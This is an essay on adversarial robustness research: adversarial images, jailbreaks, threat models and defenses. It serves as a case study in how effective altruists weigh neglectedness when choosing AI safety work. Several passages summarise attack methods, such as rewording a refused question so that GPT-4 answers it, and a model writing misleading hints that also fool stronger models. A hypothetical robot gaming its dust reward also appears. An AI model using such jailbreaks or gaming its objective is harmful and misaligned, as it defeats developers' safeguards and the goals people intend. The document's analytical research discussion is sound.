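# Adversarial robustness research as a test of neglectedness reasoning

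## Adversarial examples and the idea of a neglected problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine learning system give a wrong or harmful output. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone, or some optimization process, searches for inputs that break it. Computer scientists were already studying the problem in the 2000s, when spam filters were a typical target. Many more took it up after 2013, when researchers found the same weakness in the neural networks that had recently become good at recognising images.

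The field is also part of a debate about how people should choose what to work on. According to neglectedness reasoning, an extra researcher usually does more good on a problem that few others work on. Many people who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe applied this to adversarial robustness, saw thousands of papers, and chose other problems. Others thought this was a mistake, because models' vulnerability to adversarial examples might contribute to a catastrophe and the research had done little to fix it.

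### An image and a maths problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used a computer to search for a very small change to the pixels that would change the label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every published example "ostrich". The team had picked those photographs at random, and for every network and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong.

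Ordinary noise does not have this effect. When the same team added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial inputs are so rare that random testing almost never finds one, yet nearly every picture has one close to it. A fair share of the images that fooled one network also fooled another trained on entirely different pictures.

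Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. An image has thousands of pixels, and changing each one too slightly to notice can still change the network's output a lot if all the changes push it in the same direction. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing from the usual road but is visibly a façade from anywhere else.

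Language models have the same kind of weakness. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a small language model that learned to write misleading hints for mathematics problems. A typical hint opens with a valid or familiar step and then introduces a false one. When the researchers added one hint to each problem, the hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much stronger commercial models, although the hint-writing model had trained only against a small one.

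People worry less about wrong answers in mathematics than about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described how GPT-4 would decline a question about ending humanity and then answer the same question when it was reworded. Jailbreaks are harder to study than altered photographs. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that "harmful" has no formal definition and that a jailbreaker can type anything.

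### How researchers measure robustness

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goals. For example, the makers of a malware detector may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and very little about the reverse. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also say that researchers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, because secret details tend to leak.

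Most research on images has used the small-perturbation, or ℓp-norm, threat model. The attacker starts from a real image and may add any change whose size, measured by an ℓp-norm, stays within a fixed budget ε. The ℓ∞-norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

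The usual perturbation budgets are small enough that the right answer should stay the same. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its best-known ranking allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. This remains the standard benchmark, and *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, takes its robust models from the leaderboard at the same budget.

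Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, as researchers who use this limit know. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can rotate it or draw on it. Carlini and colleagues still defend the limit because it is precise enough for people to compare results, and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test is therefore necessary for real-world robustness, but far from sufficient.

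Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still gets right under a specified attack. Ideally it would be the share for which no permitted change causes an error, but nobody can compute that for networks of a useful size. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the system still gets right. The result is an upper bound on the ideal figure, since a better attack can only lower it. In 2021 the classifier at the top of the main RobustBench ranking, which uses small pictures in ten categories, got 92% of unaltered pictures right and had a measured robust accuracy of about 67%.

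For that reason the field relies on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the working rule that the attacker starts only once the defense is complete, makes full use of how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. Older attacks are a poor substitute because a defense can disrupt the search procedure they depend on without removing any of the inputs that fool the model. Adaptive attacks are hard to run properly, even for people who try. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests of their own.

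Adversarial training is one of two common kinds of defense. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the model's training data with the correct labels. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a network's error rate under one simple attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of success shows only that a specific attack failed.

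A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change the system's answer. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the classifier in effect takes a vote over many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and a more lopsided vote lets the proof cover larger alterations. Because the calculation relies on sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which more samples can reduce. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was provably right on 49% of images for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5, and right on 67% of unaltered images. The proof does not cover attacks other than small ℓ2 changes.

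### Two groups of researchers

The people who did this work were mostly academics and industry researchers in machine learning and computer security. Concern about attackers was only one of their motives. Carlini and colleagues also mention interest in how far machine perception falls short of human perception, and in worst-case behavior for its own sake. They illustrate the latter with a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, but a capable adversary would search for it deliberately. If the adversary can't find a failure, chance alone is unlikely to cause one either. Researchers can therefore have reason to study adversarial examples even if they don't believe any attacker exists.

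Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many chose the work because they fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control out of human hands. Some also worry about catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) observes that research on AI safety and on AI security "developed somewhat separately", with different objectives, and that specialists disagree about which field contains the other.

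There was some contact between the groups. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed adversarial robustness alongside alignment as a safety problem, and urged the field to spend less time on small ℓp changes and more on attacks that are visible or that the defender has not seen before. Carlini opened a 2024 talk to alignment researchers by admitting that he was probably among the people there who knew least about alignment.

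### Three questions for comparing problems

Many alignment researchers had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members often compare problems by three criteria, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *importance neglectedness tractability* sets out. A problem's importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved all of it. Its tractability is how much of it a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Its neglectedness is how few people and how little money it already has. A problem that already has many people and a lot of money is called crowded.

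*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses nearly the same list. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and adds a question about how well the work suits the person. A formula underlies the three questions, but both organisations describe the framework as informal, and people often apply it as a rough scorecard.

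The case for working on neglected problems is that the first people to take up a problem can pick the easiest and most valuable work, and later researchers have to choose from what remains. If that holds, the thousandth researcher adds much less than the tenth did. This is a sensible default for someone who knows little about a field, but it assumes that the earlier researchers actually did the valuable work.

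### The puzzle

In a 2022 series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a co-author rated safety problems from one to three dots for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Adversarial robustness got three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. Training AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need got the same ratings for importance and tractability, but three for neglectedness, because only a handful of people were working on it. On these ratings alone, the second problem was the better one to work on.

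*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, also describes adversarial robustness as a relatively crowded field and its progress as modest. The paper argues that many plans for aligning advanced AI would fail if the AI systems that help to train or check other systems could not resist attack, but it advises people to be selective about which robustness projects they take on.

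The field was crowded. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers by 2021, and Carlini's talk put the figure above 9,000. It was less clear whether the papers mattered for catastrophic risk. Most concerned tiny changes to images, and Carlini granted that mistaking a cat for guacamole threatens no one. By contrast, the LessWrong post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* argued that image robustness closely resembles alignment. In both cases, according to the post, people try to convey to a machine something that exists only implicitly in the human brain, and the machine matches them very well on average but goes wrong at rare points that random testing would almost never find.

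Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the small-perturbation problem, which they called a "toy", remained largely unsolved after a decade of research. Carlini advised the alignment researchers to pick problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

For a newcomer in the early 2020s who had the right skills and cared above all about preventing a catastrophe, the number of papers was a reason to stay away, but it measured effort rather than how much of the problem was left. Perhaps thousands of capable people had tried the good ideas and the problem was simply very hard, in which case one more researcher would have added little. Or perhaps most of the effort had gone into pictures, small perturbation budgets and defenses that failed against the first serious attack, and few people had worked on the part that matters for catastrophe. FAR.AI's researchers acknowledged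 the second possibility in a footnote, saying that people focused on existential risk had given robustness comparatively little attention, so parts of it might be both important and neglected. Slow progress is consistent with both explanations, but only the second would be a reason for the newcomer to enter the field.

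## How a count of researchers becomes an estimate of marginal value

The newcomer needs an estimate of marginal value, the good that one more researcher would do given how many are already at work. 80,000 Hours converts a count of researchers into this estimate with a formula that Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed in late 2014. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, the underlying criteria go back to Holden Karnofsky's work at the charity evaluator GiveWell around 2013.

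### The formula

The formula splits marginal value into three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in people) × (% increase in people ÷ extra person)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplied together, their middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person. The formula also works for money, with dollars in place of people.

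Neglectedness measures the proportional increase from adding one person to a field, which is 1/R for a field of R people. A newcomer adds 5% to a field of 20 and 0.1% to a field of 1,000.

Tractability is roughly what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in a result divided by the percentage change in the resources used to produce it. Economists usually measure the change in the result against the progress so far, but here it is a share of the whole problem. People often describe tractability by the effect of doubling the resources. When 80,000 Hours adopted this definition, it suggested that a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

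Suppose two fields, one with 20 researchers and one with 1,000, work on equally important problems. Solving either problem would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percent solved. The problems are also equally tractable, so a 1% increase in researchers solves 0.1% of either one. In the field of 20, a newcomer adds 5% to the workforce, solves 0.5% of the problem and does 5 units of good. In the field of 1,000, the same person adds 0.1%, solves 0.01% and does 0.1 units. The newcomer's marginal value is therefore 50 times greater in the smaller field. It would be greater in the larger field only if that field's importance multiplied by its tractability were more than 50 times the smaller field's. If the larger field were ten times as important and five times as tractable, the newcomer's marginal value would be the same in both.

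A 50-fold difference in field size is not decisive under 80,000 Hours' scoring system. Two points on its scale represent a factor of ten, with 10 points for a field of 10 people and 6 for a field of 1,000. A field of 20 would get about 9.4, which is 3.4 points more than the field of 1,000. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is at least 4 points, and considers 3 or less a close call. It also allows up to 4 points, a factor of 100, for how well the work suits the person. By these rules, someone with a talent for attacking neural networks could reasonably have chosen the larger field.

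### The hidden assumption

Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, and let S′(R) be the extra share of it that one more person would solve when R people are already working on it. Tractability is R × S′(R), and neglectedness is 1/R. Multiplying both by V gives a marginal value of V × S′(R), because the factors of R cancel. Anyone who knew S′(R) would therefore not need to count the people.

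*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 post by the forum user Arepo, compares this to multiplying by the number of dragons in a fantasy novel and then dividing by it. Arepo also complains that the neglectedness ratio can be lower for a larger contribution. A gift of $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 adds 0.1%, but a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million adds only 0.02%. In reply to a draft, 80,000 Hours said that its tractability factor is an elasticity. That answers the complaint about the arithmetic, because a larger R lowers one ratio and raises the other. But it also makes the count useful only to someone who can estimate the elasticity without already knowing what one more person would achieve.

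In the worked example, the phrase "equally tractable" served this purpose. Assuming equal tractability is fair if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem. Going from 20 people to 40 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with a fiftieth of the new recruits. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern. Under other patterns, the same two counts give very different estimates of marginal value. The table assumes that the two problems are equally important and follow the same curve.

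| How the share solved grows with the number of people | Marginal value in a field of 20, compared with a field of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmically: each doubling solves the same share | 50 times as high |
| As the square root: four times the people solve twice as much | about 7 times as high |
| In proportion: twice the people solve twice as much | the same |
| As the square: twice the people solve four times as much | one fiftieth |

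Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, grants that the factors multiply to give expected value when they are defined exactly, but doubts that people typically use them that way. Oesterheld expects that in practice they count people or dollars because that is easy, although the count matters only as a stand-in for whether more resources would lead to promising new work. To estimate that from the count, they need the curve of diminishing returns, and these curves differ in both scale and shape.

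Scale affects how quickly returns fall. In Arepo's example, creating a robust system of global governance takes vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so its returns should fall much more slowly. Suppose one problem takes 50 times as much work as another at every stage, and solving it does 50 times as much good. A thousand people on the larger problem will have done the same share of the work as 20 on the smaller one, and a newcomer does equal good on either. The formula gives the right answer here because the larger problem's extra importance offsets the extra people working on it.

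A count of researchers helps estimate marginal value only if it covers the same problem as the estimate of importance, which 80,000 Hours warns its readers to check. This is easy to get wrong with adversarial robustness. Someone who counts every researcher who has studied perturbed images has to ask how much good it would do to solve all the problems those researchers were working on. If they care only about failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, they should count only the people working on those failures. A narrow definition can also mislead, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. A motivated person can therefore make almost any problem look pressing by choosing how to define it.

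Work on neighbouring problems complicates the count further. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where most of the progress has probably come from general biomedical research and little from the few people trying to prevent ageing. It usually counts only the direct effort and accounts for the indirect work in its tractability estimate, because doubling a small direct effort achieves less when others have already tried many of the promising approaches. Another method is to count the indirect work at a discount. Either method should give about the same answer if applied consistently. Leaving the image researchers out of the count and then ignoring what they had already tried would make the remaining problem look too attractive.

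Supporters of head counts also argue that tractability doesn't vary enough to overturn large differences in crowdedness. Suppose doubling the resources gives an ordinary problem a 10% chance of being solved. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and few problems that easy are still open. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore be within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. This argument assumes logarithmic returns, and it fails when nobody has a plausible approach. It also doesn't settle a comparison like the worked example, because a factor of 50 is within that range.

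### Why returns might diminish

80,000 Hours uses mass immunisation to illustrate the idea that people do the best work first. Vaccinating children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a 2019 post by Michael Wiebe, qualifies this inference. More resources mean lower marginal value if other things are equal, but the more crowded cause can still be the better one if they aren't.

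Returns would diminish even if earlier researchers had picked their projects at random. A larger number of them would still have used up more of the good projects, leaving fewer for a newcomer who could recognise one.

Very good opportunities are also limited in size. In special circumstances someone might save a life for $100, but nobody could spend trillions of dollars at that rate, because they would run out of people to save. And if problems differ enormously in difficulty, a growing field will tend to solve the easy ones early and then need much more effort for each of the others.

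There is some direct evidence on whether research has diminishing returns, but the answer depends on the unit of output. Chip designers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to double the number of transistors on a chip, so returns have diminished steeply if the benefit comes from doublings. If it comes from the transistors themselves, returns have increased, because each doubling now adds around a million times as many transistors and the number added per researcher has risen tens of thousands of times over. In robustness research, neither the number of defenses nor a percentage point of robust accuracy is obviously the right unit for someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

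### What the other researchers know

Even if returns diminish in every field, crowded fields may not have lower marginal value, because people may have joined them for good reasons. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose returns are logarithmic and one more person in a field of R people does (a + u)/R units of good, where a is the part of the field's importance and tractability that the newcomer can see, and u is the part they can't see, which averages zero.

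If the people already in the field chose it for reasons unrelated to u, the newcomer can expect to do a/R units of good, which is 50 times as much in a field of 20 as in an equally promising field of 1,000. If those people knew something about u, a large R is a sign that u is high. For example, if the expected true merit of a field rises with the square root of its size, the smaller field's advantage shrinks from a factor of 50 to about 7. In the extreme case, everyone else is fully informed, shares the newcomer's values and keeps moving until no move would do more good. R is then proportional to a + u, and marginal value is the same in every occupied field, so the count doesn't help the newcomer choose among them. Empty fields are worse than occupied ones, since informed people chose to leave them empty.

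Comparing only fields that look equally important and tractable doesn't fully solve the problem. It controls for a, but the other people may be responding to u.

Some funders try to behave like the informed people in the model. *Philanthropic cause prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where possible, measures the benefits of different areas in a single unit and shifts money until another dollar would do about equal good in each. A small donor who compared those areas by budget size would learn little about where to give. Open Philanthropy still uses neglectedness, alongside importance and tractability, when it looks for exceptional new areas.

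80,000 Hours accepts the general point and says that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting a field. The clearest reason is that they don't value what the newcomer values. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that if you care about something X times as much as the average person, you should expect working on it to have X times as much impact, judged by your own values. Such differences in values may be a better guide than the number of researchers alone, because they explain why a field is small without implying that the work is poor.

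This objection is weaker against the alignment researchers who avoided adversarial robustness. Most people in the field were there for academic or commercial reasons, so their presence was little evidence of how much the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They also had no particular reason to start with the projects that would reduce it most. The usual argument for diminishing returns assumes that people choose sensibly among projects within a field, even if they choose badly among fields. That may be true of many charities, but it is less convincing when the people in the field and the newcomer disagree about what a good project is.

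### Late payoffs and slow starts

Arepo raises a separate difficulty about "clustered value problems", where the work does little or no good until someone finishes it, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating an infectious disease. If a vaccine takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally. It would make no sense to credit the early researchers with most of the value just because their tasks were easier.

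The argument is sound when the total amount of work is fixed and somebody will complete it. If the vaccine needs ten thousand researchers and only a thousand ever work on it, they won't produce a vaccine. Usually nobody knows the total in advance, and then expected returns can diminish even if the whole benefit arrives at the end. It isn't clear how far robustness is a problem of this kind. An attacker needs only one way in, which suggests that the benefit comes late, but closing some gaps still makes the attacker's search longer and more expensive.

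Very small fields have the opposite problem. While looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, saulius (2020) noticed in *A cause can be too neglected* that a cause nobody works on has no experts, mentors or organisations to join. The first people to work on it have to build the knowledge from nothing and then persuade others to care about a problem they have never heard of. A commenter on the post quoted Oesterheld's guess that in most causes the first $10,000 goes on organising, setting priorities and trying things that later turn out to be poor choices. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in the same discussion, thinks returns follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. 80,000 Hours agrees that returns may increase when a field is very small, but isn't sure, because early work also teaches people whether the problem is worth pursuing.

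Donny Feng argues in a 2026 post that S-curves are common and that the steep part can last a long time. Feng's example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment lowers costs and builds up the grids and storage that make the next panel more useful. Feng considers diminishing returns a safe assumption when contributions are separate and simply add up, as with bed nets against malaria.

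Research on adversarial examples differs from handing out bed nets because a single good attack can discredit a dozen defenses, and a shared benchmark can make hundreds of later papers easier to compare. Such interactions could raise or lower the returns to further work. A field of 20 might also still be doing its set-up work, which would reduce or even remove its fiftyfold advantage. For cases like these, MacAskill and two colleagues replaced neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which measures how existing work changes the value of further work. Leverage can also describe constant and increasing returns, but estimating it requires knowing more about the field than its size.

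The kind of resource matters too. Feng notes that a field can have plenty of money and still lack people with the right skills. In a comment under *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. By that measure, an extra person adds more effective resources when the field has more money. If progress is logarithmic in effective resources, however, the value of an extra person doesn't depend on funding and is still inversely proportional to the number of people. A rich field with few specialists would then be just as attractive to a specialist as a poor field with equally few.

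### Whether someone else would have done the work

Many people who doubt the argument from diminishing returns still avoid crowded fields because they expect others to do the same work anyway. They care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. In a field with a thousand researchers, somebody else will probably have the newcomer's idea within a year or two, while in a field with 20 that might take a decade. Feng treats this as a separate reason to favor neglected fields, and adds that moving into a little-known area may also attract others to it, which joining a famous field would not do.

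Anyone who gives a field a low score because it is crowded, and then discounts their own work because others could have done it, counts the same fact twice. Suppose a field's possible projects are ranked from best to worst, and 1,000 people are working on the top 1,000. If a newcomer takes project 400, the person who would otherwise have done it moves to another project, and so on down the list, until somebody starts project 1,001. The newcomer's counterfactual impact is the value of project 1,001, which is also their marginal value under diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours warns that informal use of its framework can lead to this kind of double counting.

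Replacement matters separately when jobs are scarce. If a laboratory will fill a post regardless, the person it hires adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. Replacement also matters when a newcomer has an idea that the rest of the field would not have tried. How likely others are to try it depends on how much of the worthwhile work they have covered or are about to cover. A large field working on a much larger problem may have covered a smaller share of that work than a small field working on a small problem. In 2020, a robustness researcher with an idea about image classifiers had good reason to expect competition. The total number of papers was a much weaker guide to whether anyone else would pursue an idea aimed at catastrophic risk.

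### Three meanings of "neglected"

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the word "neglectedness" differently. In the formula and in the reference entry *Neglectedness*, it refers only to how many people work on a problem and how much money it receives, not to whether that is too little.

In ordinary speech, a "neglected" cause is one that gets less than it should. Wiebe points out that this makes the criterion circular, because to know that a cause gets too little, one must already know that further work on it would do unusual good, which the criterion was supposed to help find out. Wiebe therefore prefers "crowdedness" for the plain quantity of resources. *Everything is neglected*, a 2026 post, adds that nearly every charitable cause receives less than it would in an ideal world, so calling a cause neglected is true but doesn't help anyone choose. Comparing it with a better-funded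 cause doesn't help either if the speaker can pick the comparison, since clean energy looks poorly funded next to universities and well funded next to farmed animals. The post recommends comparing the options a person is actually deciding between. One commenter suggested measuring the resources a problem has received as a share of what it needs, and doubted that climate change would score higher than AI safety, despite having received far more.

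Andrew Critch, an AI researcher concerned with human extinction, used a third meaning of neglect when scoring ten research areas in 2020. Critch defined it by how much technical progress an area had made relative to how much it needed, and said the scores did not measure "buzz", although buzz can predict progress by drawing people in. A popular field can therefore be far more neglected in Critch's sense than a tiny one whose problem was easy.

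Adversarial robustness shows how much these meanings of "neglected" can differ. The field had thousands of papers, so it was plainly not neglected in the sense that the formula uses. It could still have been neglected in Critch's sense, because even the small-perturbation problem was largely unsolved after a decade. Neither fact settles the newcomer's question, which was whether the field had fewer researchers than it should have had.

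Lack of progress cannot replace 1/R in the formula. A problem nobody can solve would count as severely neglected in Critch's sense however many people had worked on it, and using that score in the formula would make the problem's difficulty a reason to join. The newcomer would have to estimate separately how much another researcher could achieve.

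## Why many alignment researchers gave robustness low priority

Crowdedness was only one reason to work on something other than robustness. Some people expected companies to pay for the work, or thought more capable systems might become robust without it. Others saw little connection between small changes to images and a catastrophe, and Andrew Critch thought progress would mainly lead to systems being released sooner. The number of researchers and company spending affect how much a newcomer would add. The other three arguments, if right, would count against robustness research even if nobody were doing it.

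### Critch's scores

Critch (2020) made the fullest written case for giving robustness low priority, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch scored ten research areas out of ten on how much new work in them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad, and on how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the work. Critch also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast a score for 2030. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and assigned them with almost no deference to other researchers.

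Out-of-distribution robustness, the area closest to adversarial robustness, tied for the lowest helpfulness score. It concerns how systems handle changes in their environment, such as those between training and use.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
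| Preference learning (teaching systems what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Neglect doesn't explain why Critch gave robustness a low score for helpfulness. Critch expected interpretability to be almost as well covered as robustness by 2030 but still gave it a helpfulness score of 8. Agent foundations scored only 3, although it was the most neglected area on the list in 2020.

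Adversarial robustness is a special case of out-of-distribution robustness, which is a much wider category. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, gives the example of a self-driving car that can't cope with snow in Texas, a failure that involves no attacker. The papers that Critch recommended in the area deal with matters such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and building robust human organisations. The score of 1/10 therefore applies to the wider category, and Critch's arguments may be weaker or stronger for adversarial robustness alone.

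### Other people were already working on it

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers applied neglectedness reasoning to robustness research. They preferred "fault tolerant" alignment, meaning methods that would work even if the AI systems involved stayed vulnerable, and called that area highly neglected, unlike robustness.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, makes a broader version of the argument. It estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and says that some of their work helped with safety whether or not they intended it to. Robustness was the classic example, because a system that noise can reliably break is neither safe nor useful. The post assumes that this academic work was worth 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at alignment, but still finds that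 the academics' total contribution was at least on the same order as that of the dedicated safety researchers around effective altruism.

The result depends heavily on the discount. One review of the dedicated researchers' work in 2019 covered about 110 people. Suppose that 2% of 90,000 academics, or 1,800 people, did something relevant. With an 80% discount, they count as 360 dedicated researchers, more than three times the number in the review. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, guessed that the dedicated group did about 70% of the valuable work. With the same headcounts, the 1,800 academics would then count as only 47, a discount of about 97%. Shlegeris thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. Another commenter had no idea whether being unaware of the risk makes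 a person's research 10% or 98% less useful.

The argument from crowding therefore depends on how much of a field's work is relevant and good. A commenter called Dan, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, pointed out that research on explaining models' decisions had grown rapidly, but judged that more than 90% of it did little to show how models work. Dan concluded that research on the mechanisms was still very neglected. Dan also described robustness as a field with plenty of people and money, but didn't ask how much of its work was relevant to catastrophe. If most robustness papers were as irrelevant as Dan thought most explanation papers were, part of robustness would be neglected too, by the same reasoning.

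Someone else in the same discussion added that if two methods are substitutes, such as two ways of supervising an AI system, it doesn't matter much if one is neglected. They saw alignment and robustness as more like complements, because a safe system probably needs both. Good progress on robustness by other people would then be a reason to work on alignment. Slow progress on robustness would mean that success in alignment might not be enough.

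### Companies would pay for it

Critch expected out-of-distribution robustness to keep becoming less neglected because companies can't sell AI products that break in new surroundings. In Critch's view, the need to cope with changing environments had never been particularly neglected in the history of automation and was unlikely to become so.

When Dan worked in radiology, hospital images differed enough from the training data that Dan's team had to build extra AI models to spot outliers and to check that each scan showed the right body part the right way up. Dan believed every major company trying to deploy machine learning had similar trouble, and objected to how much effective altruist funding went to problems that the market would pay to solve.

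*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel on a house-cleaning robot. If its makers reward it only for reducing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so its makers have to find a better way to give it goals before they can sell it. This is an alignment problem, but companies have the same commercial incentive to solve robustness problems.

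In both cases the customer sees the failure. A clinic will notice within days that its software can't read sideways scans. But a weakness to adversarial examples can go unnoticed until someone looks for it, and the person harmed may not be a customer. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch argued that existential risk is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people outside the transaction. Companies have the least reason to pay to prevent those harms. The 2020 post similarly concedes that, although ordinary legal liability discourages every harm short of an existential one, the incentive may not grow in proportion to the stakes.

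Nisan, a commenter on Critch's post, would have accepted Critch's low opinion of alignment research if any product that passed a company's internal review and didn't immediately cause lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan didn't believe that, and concluded that people would have to make a special effort because "the free market might not give it to us". The comment was about alignment, but relying on companies to make AI robust raises the same question of whether a product can be good enough to sell without being safe enough.

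In a reply to another commenter, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, Critch wrote that reliability is "a strongly dominant factor" when companies decide whether to deploy a technology. This counters the worry that companies care too little about reliability in general, but it doesn't settle whether they would test for failures that only a determined attacker or a powerful search would find.

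Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, thought the incentives might well be as strong as Critch supposed. Existing incentives were the main reason Shah had put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure as low as 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about it. But a 10% risk is still enormous, and Shah disagreed with Critch's view that governance was the much harder problem.

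Companies later hired people to work on adversarial robustness. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists jailbreak robustness among the jobs of Google DeepMind's safety teams, along with banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. This fits the prediction that companies will spend money on failures that threaten their products, but it doesn't show that they will spend enough to prevent a catastrophe.

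### An earlier release date

Critch's other main argument is that robustness research might not make deployed systems more reliable. Suppose a company releases a product as soon as its reliability reaches some fixed level. Better research lets the company release the product sooner, but the product is no more reliable at release, so the public faces the same risk earlier.

Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. For instance, a company might release a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total. Research that improved reliability would then lead the company to release systems that were more reliable but somewhat slower, so the public would get some of the benefit.

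Suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and would each improve by one point a year, but extra research raises reliability's growth to 1.5 points a year.

| Company's rule | Release without extra research | Release with extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 5 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3.3, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed must reach 10 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

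Christiano's objection refutes the conclusion that nothing is gained, but it doesn't prove that the research is good on balance. The release comes sooner under either rule, so people would still have to weigh a more reliable system against having one less year to prepare for it.

Critch confirmed that this was the disagreement and said that treating reliability as the only factor was roughly correct. Critch said the research did little directly for humanity's long-term future, but did not call it dangerous and opposed any attempt to discourage people from discussing it.

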